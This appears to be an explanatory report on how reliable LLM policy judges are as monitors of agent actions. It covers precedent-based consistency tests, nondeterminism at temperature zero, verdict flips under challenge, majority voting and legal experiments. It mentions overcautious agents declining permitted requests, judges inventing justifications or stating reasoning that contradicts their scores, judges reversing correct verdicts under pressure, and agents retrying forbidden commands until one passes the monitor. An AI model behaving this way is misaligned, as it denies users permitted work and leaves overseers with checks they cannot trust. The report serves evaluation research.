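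A conflict rate of 25% is worse than it may look, because a judge that flipped a coin would score about 33%, not 50%. When two cases differ in strength, a coin produces four equally likely combinations of verdicts. The test leaves out the one in which only the stronger case is a violation, and one of the other three is a conflict. More generally, for a judge that flags a random share $p$ of cases, the expected share of conflicts among such pairs is

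$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p(1-p)}$$

The conflict rate is about 10% for a judge that flags one case in ten at random, and zero for a judge that clears every case. An operator should therefore compare a judge's conflict rate with that of random verdicts at the same flagging frequency. With only four pairs, the difference between 25% and 33% is not meaningful.

### Consistency in real data

For *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) wrote software that applies the result model to whole datasets to find out what kinds of data fit it. They count cases instead of pairs. A case is inconsistent if another case in the data forces the opposite outcome, and the consistency percentage is the share of cases that are not inconsistent. In the six-case log, cases 3 and 6 are inconsistent, so the percentage is 67%.

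Their software also handles features that come in degrees, such as a person's age. It uses statistical methods to determine which outcome a higher value of each feature favors. Two methods produced different results for the welfare data, so the last row has two figures.

| Dataset | Cases | What the label records | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, six features | 5,873 | Whether the person reoffended within two years | 8.1% |
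| COMPAS, age and prior offenses only | 1,342 | Whether the person reoffended within two years | 4.2% |
| COMPAS, relabeled, age and prior offenses only | 907 | The prediction of a fixed rule | 100% |
| Dutch tort law | 1,024 | Whether a formal version of the law requires repair of the damage | 98.6% |
| Fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | Whether the person meets the benefit's conditions | 48.5% or 71.1% |

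COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The news outlet ProPublica published data on people it had assessed in Broward County, Florida. The labels in this data record what people went on to do, and one person's reoffending sets no precedent for the next, so the 8.1% in the first row doesn't measure anyone's decisions. The researchers then replaced those labels with a rule that predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three. Consistency on the same two features rose from 4.2% to 100%.

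A few outliers caused most of the inconsistency in the COMPAS data. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offenses who did not reoffend. More than two-thirds of the people in the data looked no more likely to reoffend than he did on any of the six features. His case therefore forced the outcome "did not reoffend" on 4,036 people, 1,765 of whom had reoffended. Another outlier was a 49-year-old woman with no prior offenses who did reoffend. Her case forced the opposite outcome on almost 5,000 people.

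A policy judge's log could have the same problem. Changing one verdict in the invented log, so that the judge cleared the agent in case 2, would cut the share of consistent cases from 67% to 33% and raise the conflict rate from 25% to 43%. An operator who gets a bad score should look for a few odd verdicts before concluding that the judge is erratic throughout. One way is to find the fewest verdicts that would have to be removed to make the log consistent. That number is one for the log as it stands and two if the judge had cleared the agent in case 2.

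A second paper, *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024), tests the program's own outputs, which are closer to decisions. The team first compared COMPAS risk scores with the facts that ProPublica had collected, such as age, sex and prior offenses. Between 0% and 14% of the 11,671 records were consistent, depending on the type of score and the method. The researchers attribute this to facts that COMPAS uses but ProPublica didn't have, including drug problems. A person who looks low-risk in the data may therefore have a high score for a good reason.

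Van Woerkom and colleagues then looked at the supervision level COMPAS recommends for each person, on a scale from 1 to 4. The level depends mainly on the program's own risk scores, which are in the data. Consistency was 84% with the raw scores and 100% after conversion to a ten-point scale. The increase should have been impossible, because grouping scores into ten bands can only make more people comparable. The conversion in the data was faulty. One man with a raw score of 0.14 for general reoffending had a 7 on the ten-point scale, while another with a lower raw score, 0.11, had an 8. As far as they know, nobody had noticed this in years of work on the dataset.

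Neither paper tests a language model, so an operator can't use the percentages to predict how a policy judge will perform. But the COMPAS results suggest that a low score can come from erratic decisions, missing facts or errors in the records, and an operator can't tell which from the score alone.

### Incomplete lists and matters of degree

The test's most obvious weakness is that it depends on the list of factors. Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021), in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*, consider case bases in which identical descriptions have opposite outcomes. They trace this either to an error or to a vocabulary too limited to express the difference. In their example, only one of two homicide defendants was found guilty, but the record describes them identically because it had no way to express that the other was a minor.

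An operator who finds the conflict between cases 3 and 6 should therefore reread both records. The agent in case 6 may have saved its backup to a temporary folder that the system emptied overnight. In that case, it would be sensible to add a factor for whether the backup survived, which would remove the conflict.

Because no two cases are exactly alike, an operator can explain away any conflict by adding a factor that distinguishes them. Each new factor tends to reduce the number of pairs that the test can compare. With a long enough list of factors, no verdict would commit the judge to any other, and even a completely erratic judge would have no conflicts. For the test to be fair, the operator must fix the list before looking at the conflicts. The operator should also report how many pairs were comparable.

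The model also assumes that each factor always favors the same side, which is false for the welfare benefit in the table. The benefit pays for visits to a spouse in hospital. To qualify, the claimant has to live near the hospital if the spouse stays there, but far away if the spouse is an outpatient, so distance can favor either side. When van Woerkom and colleagues removed the features that could favor either side and relabeled the cases to match, consistency rose to 100%. A single exact rule had produced every label, so the low scores had come from the way the model represented the cases.

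Factors can also be matters of degree. For example, an operator could replace V1, "the files were in current use", with the number of days since the user last opened the file. If the judge found a violation for a file opened five days ago, it would then have to find one for a file opened yesterday, other things being equal. It could still decide either way about a file opened last month.

In *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson consider this an unnecessary complication. They would settle questions of degree when assigning factors, then apply the constraint to factors alone. This keeps the model simple, but it can create false conflicts. With a cutoff of seven days, a file opened yesterday and one opened six days ago both get V1. If the judge protects the first file and not the second, the test reports a conflict, although treating them differently may be reasonable.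 For auditing a log, it is probably better to keep the number of days whenever the record contains it.

Another objection is that precedents should constrain later decisions issue by issue rather than as whole cases, as Bench-Capon and Atkinson argue in *Precedential Constraint*. Suppose, in the backup case, that the file policy treats any deletion the user did not permit as a violation, whether or not the user could lose work. On the issue of permission, A then established that V2 outweighs C1. The backup bears only on the possible loss of work, so it gives the judge no reason to decide permission differently. A judge who could distinguish A by comparing whole cases therefore has to follow it when comparing issue by issue. In the log, cases 3 and 4 would then both conflict with case 1.

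### When precedents conflict

Horty's models start from a consistent case base, but real ones are often inconsistent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example from trade secret law. In one case, the plaintiff had taken security measures but had disclosed the secret, and the product could be reverse engineered. The plaintiff won. In another, the plaintiff had taken security measures and disclosed nothing, the defendant had used deception, and the product could again be reverse engineered. This plaintiff lost despite having the stronger case. If a new case has all four factors, the first precedent forces a win for the plaintiff and the second forces a loss.

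The conflict in the invented log has the same effect. If the facts of case 3 came up again, case 3 would force "compliant" and case 6 would force "violation". The six verdicts settle 26 of the 64 possible combinations of factors, force both verdicts in two, and leave 36 open.

The factors can't resolve such a conflict, so courts also consider who decided each precedent and when. Di Florio and colleagues model this on the civil courts of England and Wales. A court narrows down the relevant precedents in steps:

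1. It sets aside decisions by courts that have no authority over it. County Courts, at the bottom of the hierarchy, bind nobody.
2. It considers only earlier decisions. Two decisions from the same day or week may count as simultaneous, because neither court could have read the other's.
3. It drops any precedent that a court with the power to do so has since overruled. A higher court can overrule a lower one, and some courts can overrule themselves.
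4. It drops decisions made *per incuriam*, which means in ignorance of a precedent that was binding at the time.
5. If the remaining precedents still conflict, it follows the most recent decision of the highest court.

An operator could similarly rank decisions by who made them, with the team that wrote the policy at the top, human reviewers below it and the policy judge at the bottom. If a human reviewer had decided case 6 and the policy judge had decided case 3, case 6 would prevail and old_drafts would be a violation.

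If the policy judge issued both verdicts, rank wouldn't help. Going by date would favor case 6, assuming the log is in order. But a court that overrules itself normally departs from its earlier decision knowingly, and a policy judge that receives only the policy and the current case can't see its earlier verdicts. If those verdicts are supposed to bind it, a later one that contradicts them looks more like a decision made *per incuriam* than an overruling. On that view, case 3 stands, case 6 has no authority and old_drafts is open again. It would be better for a person to review both cases and record which verdict was right, since that decision would outrank both.

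## Does a judge give the same case the same verdict twice?

The conflict between cases 3 and 6 in the invented log might be due to chance, because the judge ruled on each case only once. If it clears the agent in case 3 in only six runs out of ten, another run could easily have returned "violation", and the log would have shown no conflict. Before comparing verdicts on similar cases, an operator needs to know how often the judge's verdict on a single case changes between runs.

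### Why temperature zero is not enough

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At a temperature of 1.0, a token with a probability of 30% is picked 30% of the time. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so identical input should produce identical output.

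In practice, a judge often doesn't give the same case the same verdict twice. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

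The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. The calculations for one user's answer therefore vary slightly with how busy the server is. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that token. In a policy judge's reasoning, the near-tie might come where the model writes whether "tidy up" covers old_drafts.

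When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order in which they were done, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, their best version took 42 seconds instead of 26. An operator who runs an open judge on their own machines could accept that slowdown, but one who pays for access to a closed model depends on the provider to make the change.

Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that Japan's AI Safety Institute didn't set the temperature in its open-source safety-evaluation code, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. On items near the boundary between pass and fail, up to about half of the verdicts disagreed over 20 runs. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the disagreement, but the verdicts on one or two of the seven borderline items still changed. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting.

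### How often verdicts change when nothing relevant does

*Jagged Judges* (Meta, August 2026) compares nine models on 14 judging tasks, which cover unsafe content, toxicity, responses to political questions, and whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The judge either picks one of two verdicts or gives a score on a five-point scale, where only a move of two or more points counts as a change. The researchers mostly picked borderline items, because verdicts on easy ones would rarely change.

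Three of their tests add no information to the case. In the first, they submitted each item ten times unchanged, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. In the second, they submitted it ten more times with a random 64-character string in the prompt and an instruction to ignore the string. In the third, they presented two opposing arguments about the item in both orders. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed in each test. Its last column shows what happened when someone disputed the verdict, which the next part of this section explains.

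| Judge | Identical rerun | Random string | Arguments reordered | Verdict disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 1.1% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 49% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.1% | 5.7% | 2.7% | 49% |
| Grok-4.1 | 3.1% | 4.9% | 4.1% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 4.6% | 6.6% | 3.3% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 9.9% | 6.4% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 21% |
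| GPT-5.2 | 6.4% | 7.0% | 2.9% | 30% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 11.7% | 11.8% | 5.4% | 19% |

The paper reports an average of 2% to 9% across the three tests, depending on the model. For every judge, the random string changed at least slightly more verdicts than repetition alone. Making reruns identical would therefore not make a judge consistent, because meaningless differences between two inputs can still change the verdict in a close case.

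Grok-4.1 changed far more verdicts on identical reruns when it reasoned before answering. This may be because a longer answer gives two runs more places to diverge, but the comparison covers only one pair of models.

When a judge is rerun on identical input, the verdicts that change tend to come from a small share of the items. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had four judges pick the better of two answers, with ten runs each at temperature zero. On one benchmark, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed 0.13% of the time, compared with 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's ten verdicts matched on all but about one item in eight. On those items, two runs disagreed roughly 40% of the time, which is what a split of 7 to 3 or 8 to 2 produces. These rates may be too low, because Ayyagari didn't stop the provider from reusing stored answers.

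### When someone disputes the verdict

Most policy judges give a verdict and never receive an objection. Judges of agent actions are more likely to face one, since a denied agent can try again, and a platform could let users appeal to a judge automatically. The Meta researchers therefore also disputed each verdict for up to ten turns, using four kinds of scripted challenge, a mixture of the four, and a debate with a second model that adapted its arguments. The last column of the table averages the results for all six.

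The paper's headline result is that 25–71% of verdicts changed under scripted challenges and 62–91% changed in the debates. Both ranges match the paper's task averages over the nine judges, so they show how much the results varied between tasks, not between models. The first range matches only the results for the most effective scripted challenge on tasks with two possible verdicts. The second counts a verdict as changed if at least one of three debating models changed it.

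The judges that were most consistent when rerun on the same case tended to change their verdicts most often when challenged. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the first and last columns of the table is about −0.73. The three models that reasoned before answering (both Gemini models and Grok-4.1 Reasoning) changed the fewest verdicts under challenge, although none of them was especially consistent on reruns. Nine models are too few to establish a rule, but these results show that an operator can't use a repetition test to predict how a judge will respond to an appeal.

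Where the items had correct labels, 56–63% of the verdict changes under scripted challenges moved away from the correct label, as did 70% of those in the debates. If a judge is right on 60% of two-way verdicts and reverses some of them at random, about 60% of its reversals will be mistakes. The result therefore suggests that the judges were mostly not using the challenges to find their errors, but it doesn't show that challenges overturn correct verdicts more readily than wrong ones.

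Choosing hard items raised some of these rates. The scripted challenges changed 12–20% of verdicts on an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, compared with 18–29% on the hard items. In the debates, about 70% of verdicts changed on both samples. These results support Anthropic's decision to remove the agent's explanations from the record before its classifier evaluates an action.

### Repeated legal questions

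*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested whether models give the same answer when asked the same legal question repeatedly. The researchers took 500 US appeals court decisions on which the judges had split two to one and had a model summarize the facts and both sides' arguments. They then asked three leading models of the time which side should win, putting each question to each model 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked each side at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, whose temperature was fixed at 1.0, did so on 14 of 50 questions.

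These figures are not comparable with the flip rates above, because one different answer in 20 makes a question count as unstable. If a model picks the same side 99% of the time, two runs differ 2% of the time, but 20 runs include at least one different answer 18% of the time.

Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, though that is about twice as many as chance would produce. Questions that were unstable for one model were therefore often stable for another, even though experienced judges had disagreed about every question. A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis. The models had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next.

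National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) reports a newer test of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, with 1,000 runs per task. The models were 97–100% consistent on multiple-choice questions about the law, but only 17–61% consistent when they applied the law to complicated new facts. Consistency rose to 62–92% on simpler versions of the same kind of analysis. An answer counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched, so outcomes presumably changed less often than these figures suggest.

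### Same verdict, different reasons

In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) measured verdicts and reasons separately. Four models, the newest of them Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether AI-written performance reviews and career statements had followed their instructions. Some instructions were objective, such as a word limit or a list of skills to include, and others were subjective, such as a constructive tone. They judged each of 320 texts 90 times at temperature zero.

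Agreement was above 99% for both objective and subjective instructions. It was slightly higher for the subjective ones, though one would expect objective instructions to produce steadier verdicts. On the career statements, agreement was 99.99% for subjective instructions and 99.30% for objective ones.

The stated reasons varied much more than the verdicts. When a judge checked a word limit, its most common word count appeared in only 19% of runs for the reviews and 30% for the career statements. It kept returning the same verdict while miscounting in different ways. Reasons were much steadier when the judge only had to find something in the text. For a required phrase, the most common reason appeared in 99% of runs. For subjective instructions, it appeared in 35% to 83% of runs. The lower end of that range may overstate the variation, because the software that grouped the reasons used a strict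 threshold and could have counted two phrasings of one reason as different.

These were probably easy cases. Shergadwala notes that most texts passed, and raises the possibility that the judges defaulted to "yes" and made up a justification. High agreement among such verdicts is only weak evidence that a judge would be consistent on a case like old_drafts.

Under the reason model of precedent, unstable reasons can commit a judge to different verdicts in later cases, even when its verdict on the precedent itself never changes. For example, a judge might find a violation in precedent A on every run, but cite the request to be consulted (V2) in one run and the files in current use (V1) in the next. An operator who wants to record reasons should first check that the judge gives the same reasons when the case is rerun.

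### Paraphrased and translated cases

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on 300 chatbot responses to requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring. They had GPT-4o Mini rewrite each response in ten ways and translated the originals into five other languages with Google Translate. Each judge answered six yes-or-no questions about every version, including whether the response was safe.

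The table shows how often each judge's safety verdicts matched across the paraphrases. Krippendorff's alpha is a measure of agreement similar to kappa that can handle more than two verdicts per case.

| Judge | Matching safety verdicts | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 98.9% | 0.13 |
| Command A | 98.4% | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.5% | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.8% | 0.65 |
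| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 0.34 |

GPT-4o Mini had the highest raw agreement but nearly the lowest alpha. It called almost everything safe, so its verdicts would have matched whatever the text said. Across translations, it had 100% agreement and an undefined alpha, the same as the judge that always answers "compliant". Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict more often, but its verdicts depended more on the content of the response.

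Judges were more consistent when the answer was visible in the text. When they judged whether the chatbot had refused to answer, alpha across paraphrases was 0.63 to 0.82. They were also more consistent on violence and other overt harms than on the advice. Alpha for safety across languages was 0.37 to 0.80 for the overt harms and 0.09 to 0.58 for the advice (excluding GPT-4o Mini's undefined score).

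Rewording probably has a smaller effect than the study measured, for two reasons. First, some paraphrases changed how strongly the response endorsed its conclusion. Calling an applicant a strong candidate is riskier advice than saying the applicant may be suitable, so a judge could reasonably treat the two differently. Second, the judges ran at their default temperatures and the study has no baseline of identical reruns, so some verdicts may have changed through random variation.

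Paraphrasing the policy instead of the case raises other problems, which a later section covers, as does changing the facts.

### What majority voting buys

The obvious remedy for random variation is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose the judge returns "violation" on a case with probability $p$, independently in each run. For an odd number of runs $n$, the majority verdict is "violation" with probability

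$$M_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

and two separate majority votes disagree with probability $2M_n(1-M_n)$. If $p$ is 80%, two single runs disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. A five-run majority returns "violation" 94.2% of the time, so two such majorities disagree 2 × 0.942 × 0.058 = 11% of the time.

| Runs per vote | $p$ = 95% | $p$ = 80% | $p$ = 60% | $p$ = 50% |
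|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 32% | 48% | 50% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 19% | 46% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 11% | 43% | 50% |
| 11 | under 0.1% | 2.3% | 37% | 50% |
| 51 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 14% | 50% |

Voting across repeated runs works well when the judge clearly leans toward one verdict, but it barely helps on the closest cases unless the operator runs the judge dozens of times.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found the same pattern in real verdicts. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each at a temperature of 1.0. On average, 13.6% of runs went against the majority. (For a case with an 80–20 split, this measure is 20%, while the chance that two runs disagree is 32%.) A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Matching it 90% of the time took three runs, and 95% took 11. For the 15 least stable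 questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%.

Yagubyan recommends at least 10 runs, 20 for published research, and 50 for high-stakes comparisons such as whether to release a model. These numbers are probably too high for routine policy decisions, because they are meant for judges run at temperature zero but are based on a curve from runs at 1.0. At zero, the two models' flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Ayyagari asks for at least five runs, but the purpose is to report how noisy a judge is, not to settle individual cases.

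Running every case 10 times would also waste most of the runs on cases whose verdicts never change. An operator can stop a five-run vote as soon as three verdicts match, which takes 3.6 runs on average when $p$ is 80%, and close to three on easy cases. But a case isn't necessarily easy if its first three verdicts match, because that happens 52% of the time when $p$ is 80%. Disagreement between different models may be a better warning. In the Meta study, verdicts changed under challenge more often on items where the nine judges' first verdicts were more evenly split. That split predicted the changes better than one judge's own reruns did (an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.42).

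Voting is most attractive when an agent can keep trying. Suppose a judge has a 90% chance of denying each version of a forbidden command. If the agent tries three versions, the chance that at least one gets through is 27% when the judge runs once per version, and about 2.5% when it runs five times and the majority verdict is used.

### Why voting cannot remove a steady bias

All of these benefits depend on the judge reaching the right verdict more often than not. Suppose deleting old_drafts was a violation, but the judge reads "tidy up" as permission and clears the agent 80% of the time. A single run is wrong 80% of the time, a five-run majority 94%, and an 11-run majority 99%. Voting makes the judge more likely to return whichever verdict it already favors, whether or not that verdict is correct.

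Yagubyan's data contain a bias that repeated runs did not average out. GPT-4o mini judged each of 29 questions 50 times, and on 21 questions most of its verdicts favored the answer labeled A. Yagubyan attributes this to a preference for whichever answer comes first, but GPT-4o mini had also written all the A answers, so it may have preferred its own work.

A real set of cases will contain both kinds of error. Suppose a judge leans toward the right verdict on 70 of 100 close cases and the wrong one on the other 30, and gives the verdict it leans toward with 80% probability on each run. Replacing a single run with a five-run majority cuts disagreement between repeated verdicts from 32% to 11%, but only cuts the error rate from 38% to 32%. With unlimited runs, disagreement would disappear, but the judge would still get the same 30 cases wrong.

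## Do judges tell relevant differences from irrelevant ones?

A judge can return the same verdict on every rerun and still base it on irrelevant facts. Researchers can check for this by changing one fact in a case and comparing the verdicts on the two versions. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) presents a set of tests for legal AI based on the distinction between legally relevant and irrelevant changes.

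A researcher needs to test both relevant and irrelevant changes, because a judge that reverses its verdict after any change could pass a test of only relevant ones, and a judge that clears every case could pass a test of only irrelevant ones. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests agents rather than judges, addresses this problem by scoring requests in pairs. The agent is authorized to carry out one request in each pair but not the other, and it passes only if it handles both correctly. In one family of tasks, ten models acted on neither request in up to 48.4% of pairs. This inaction would have looked correct if the researchers had tested only the unauthorized requests.

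The same scoring works for a policy judge. Suppose an agent deletes old_drafts in two records that differ only in what the user wrote:

| "Delete old_drafts" | "Leave old_drafts alone" | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Violation | The judge responds to the permission |
| Compliant | Compliant | The judge misses the prohibition |
| Violation | Violation | The judge reacts to the deletion itself |
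| Violation | Compliant | The judge misreads both records, or its verdicts are noise |

A judge that clears everything gets half of these records right, as does one that flags everything, but neither gets a single pair right.

### A war crimes appeal

Legal scholars have run tests like this on professional judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case. A military chief had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The outcome of the appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help toward those crimes.

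The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Half of the judges received a precedent under which this proof was unnecessary, which supported upholding the conviction. The others received one under which it was necessary, which supported reversing it. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Each judge decided one of the four resulting versions of the case. This two-by-two design separates the effect of the precedent from the effect of sympathy, and in two of the versions the precedent supports one outcome while sympathy favors the other.

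The researchers counted the precedent as legally relevant and the defendant's character as irrelevant, but both labels are slightly too simple. The precedent was persuasive but not binding, and remorse could be weak evidence of the defendant's state of mind.

The share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendant's character. Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the case to 91 law students in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making*, and found that the precedent affected the students' decisions but the defendant's character did not.

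In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They ran each version of the case 25 times at a temperature of 0.7. Posner and Saran (2025) had already posted the main results in January 2025. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups that they report.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Federal judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
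|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Switching the precedent lowered GPT-4o's rate from 98% to 76% and the students' from 92% to 60%. Switching the defendant made no significant difference to either. The judges ruled against the unsympathetic defendant 93% of the time and the sympathetic one 56% of the time. This gap is below 45 points because the figures include corrections to the verdicts of three judges who had apparently entered the wrong one. Each of the judges' percentages is based on about eight people.

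Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly, but this overstates their results. When the precedent supported reversal, the model still upheld the conviction in about three runs out of four. They suspect the model leans toward upholding convictions, since appeals courts uphold most of the decisions they review. When the researchers repeated all 100 runs with the same random seeds, 24 verdicts changed, although the overall pattern held.

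Prompting did not get GPT-4o to decide like the federal judges. When told that real judges consider sympathy, it still showed no sign of being influenced by sympathy, and the precedent no longer affected its decisions. When told to follow legal realism, the view that judges do and sometimes should look beyond the formal law, it still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction every time the precedent supported doing so, but gave policy arguments for that result.

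Results for newer models were mixed. Gemini 3 Pro responded to the precedent but not to how sympathetic the defendant was. Llama 4 Scout responded to both. GPT-4.1 responded to sympathy at one temperature setting, and at another its decisions shifted in the opposite direction to the precedent. Posner and Saran suggest that sympathy effects appeared because these models received the full documents, whereas GPT-4o worked partly from summaries that might have dropped subtle cues. But GPT-4o received the statement of facts and the briefs in full, and only those documents described the defendant's character, so differences between the models seem a likelier cause.

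### A car accident and a cap on damages

A war crimes appeal is not a typical case, so Posner and Saran turned to a more ordinary one. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had tested 61 federal judges on it in 2017 and 2018. A woman is badly injured in a car driven by her friend, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. At the time, Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. The judge must decide only which state's law applies.

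Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a more flexible standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived at the time. They varied the court, the location of the accident (with the shared home always in the other state) and which person was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

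In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 each version of the case 25 times in 2025. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in 52% of their decisions. Changing the court or the location of the accident always reversed GPT-5's decision, as it should have, and changing which party was more sympathetic never did.

The judges' results depended on what the law required:

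| Court | Correct law: Nebraska, no cap | Correct law: Kansas, capped |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | 7 of 8 judges correct | 3 of 5 correct |
| South Dakota (standard) | 16 of 25 correct | 6 of 23 correct |

Overall, 77% of judges followed the rule and 46% followed the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant, with only 13 judges in the Wyoming group. Sympathy for one side had no detectable effect. The cap may have had an effect, since judges were right 70% of the time when the correct law gave the victim full compensation and 32% of the time when it didn't. Posner and Saran argue that judges found the cap unjust and that a flexible standard made it easier to avoid.

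Some models also did worse under the standard:

| Decision-maker | Followed the law | When the standard replaced the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | No change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | No change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | Worse |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Worse |
| o4-mini | 79% | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | Worse |
| Federal judges | 52% | Worse, but not significantly |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | No significant change |
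| GPT-4.1 | 50% | Rose from 0% to 100% |

GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where the two people had lived, even when told that the court had moved. It was therefore right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case.

GPT-4o made all 21 of its errors in cases where the standard led to the cap. In seven of those errors, it mentioned that Nebraska had no cap. In 12, it looked at where the two people lived after the accident instead of where they lived when it happened, a mistake the federal judges made about as often.

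Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has a single right answer, because the test lists several contacts to consider and the materials gave judges grounds to choose a law other than that of the shared home. If Posner and Saran are right, GPT-5's 100% score under the standard measures agreement with Klerman and Spamann's reading of the law. The comparison under Wyoming's rule is then cleaner. GPT-5 scored 100% under that rule, and 13 judges scored 77%.

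### When a verdict should flip and when it should not

Each of these experiments uses a single legal dispute. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that generates such tests from any set of cases. The research organization RAND released the software in March 2026. A language model rewrites each response so that the correct verdict reverses. It also produces versions whose verdict should stay the same, such as a paraphrase or a copy with extra blank lines.

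The team tested four judges on HarmBench, which covers harmful content, and FORTRESS, which covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety. The table shows how often verdicts matched the expected ones, averaged across the four judges.

| Change to the response | Should the verdict change? | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning reversed | Yes | 63% | 50% |
| None (identical copies) | No | 68% | 83% |
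| Layout (three versions) | No | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | No | 72% | 58% |
| Longer version | No | 77% | 65% |

These scores measure accuracy, not how often a judge changes its verdict. A judge that was wrong about the original and stays wrong after a layout change fails the layout test without changing its verdict. The scores for identical copies are therefore the baseline. On FORTRESS, the judges did well on identical copies but no better than chance when the meaning was reversed. On HarmBench, reversing the meaning lowered accuracy only slightly, and some layout changes lowered it more.

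The second table gives each judge's average over all the tests on three benchmarks. In the third benchmark, PERSUADE, judges score a student's essay from 1 to 6, which is harder to match than a yes or no. The last two columns come from AgentHarm, where the researchers planted a violation in 16 records of agents at work and edited another 16 to meet the criteria.

| Judge | HarmBench | FORTRESS | PERSUADE | Planted violations missed | Acceptable records flagged |
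|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74% | 79% | 53% | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 70% | 48% | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 63% | 53% | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% | 69% | 37% | 5 of 16 (Opus 4.5) | 1 of 16 (Opus 4.5) |

The team used Claude Opus 4.5 for the agent records because Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning often contradicted the score it returned. Opus and Gemini were both 81% accurate, but Opus missed more planted violations than the other judges, while Gemini raised more false alarms. With 16 records of each kind, either difference could be due to chance. The other benchmarks used similarly few items per test, so the harness is more useful as a method for testing judges than as a ranking of them.

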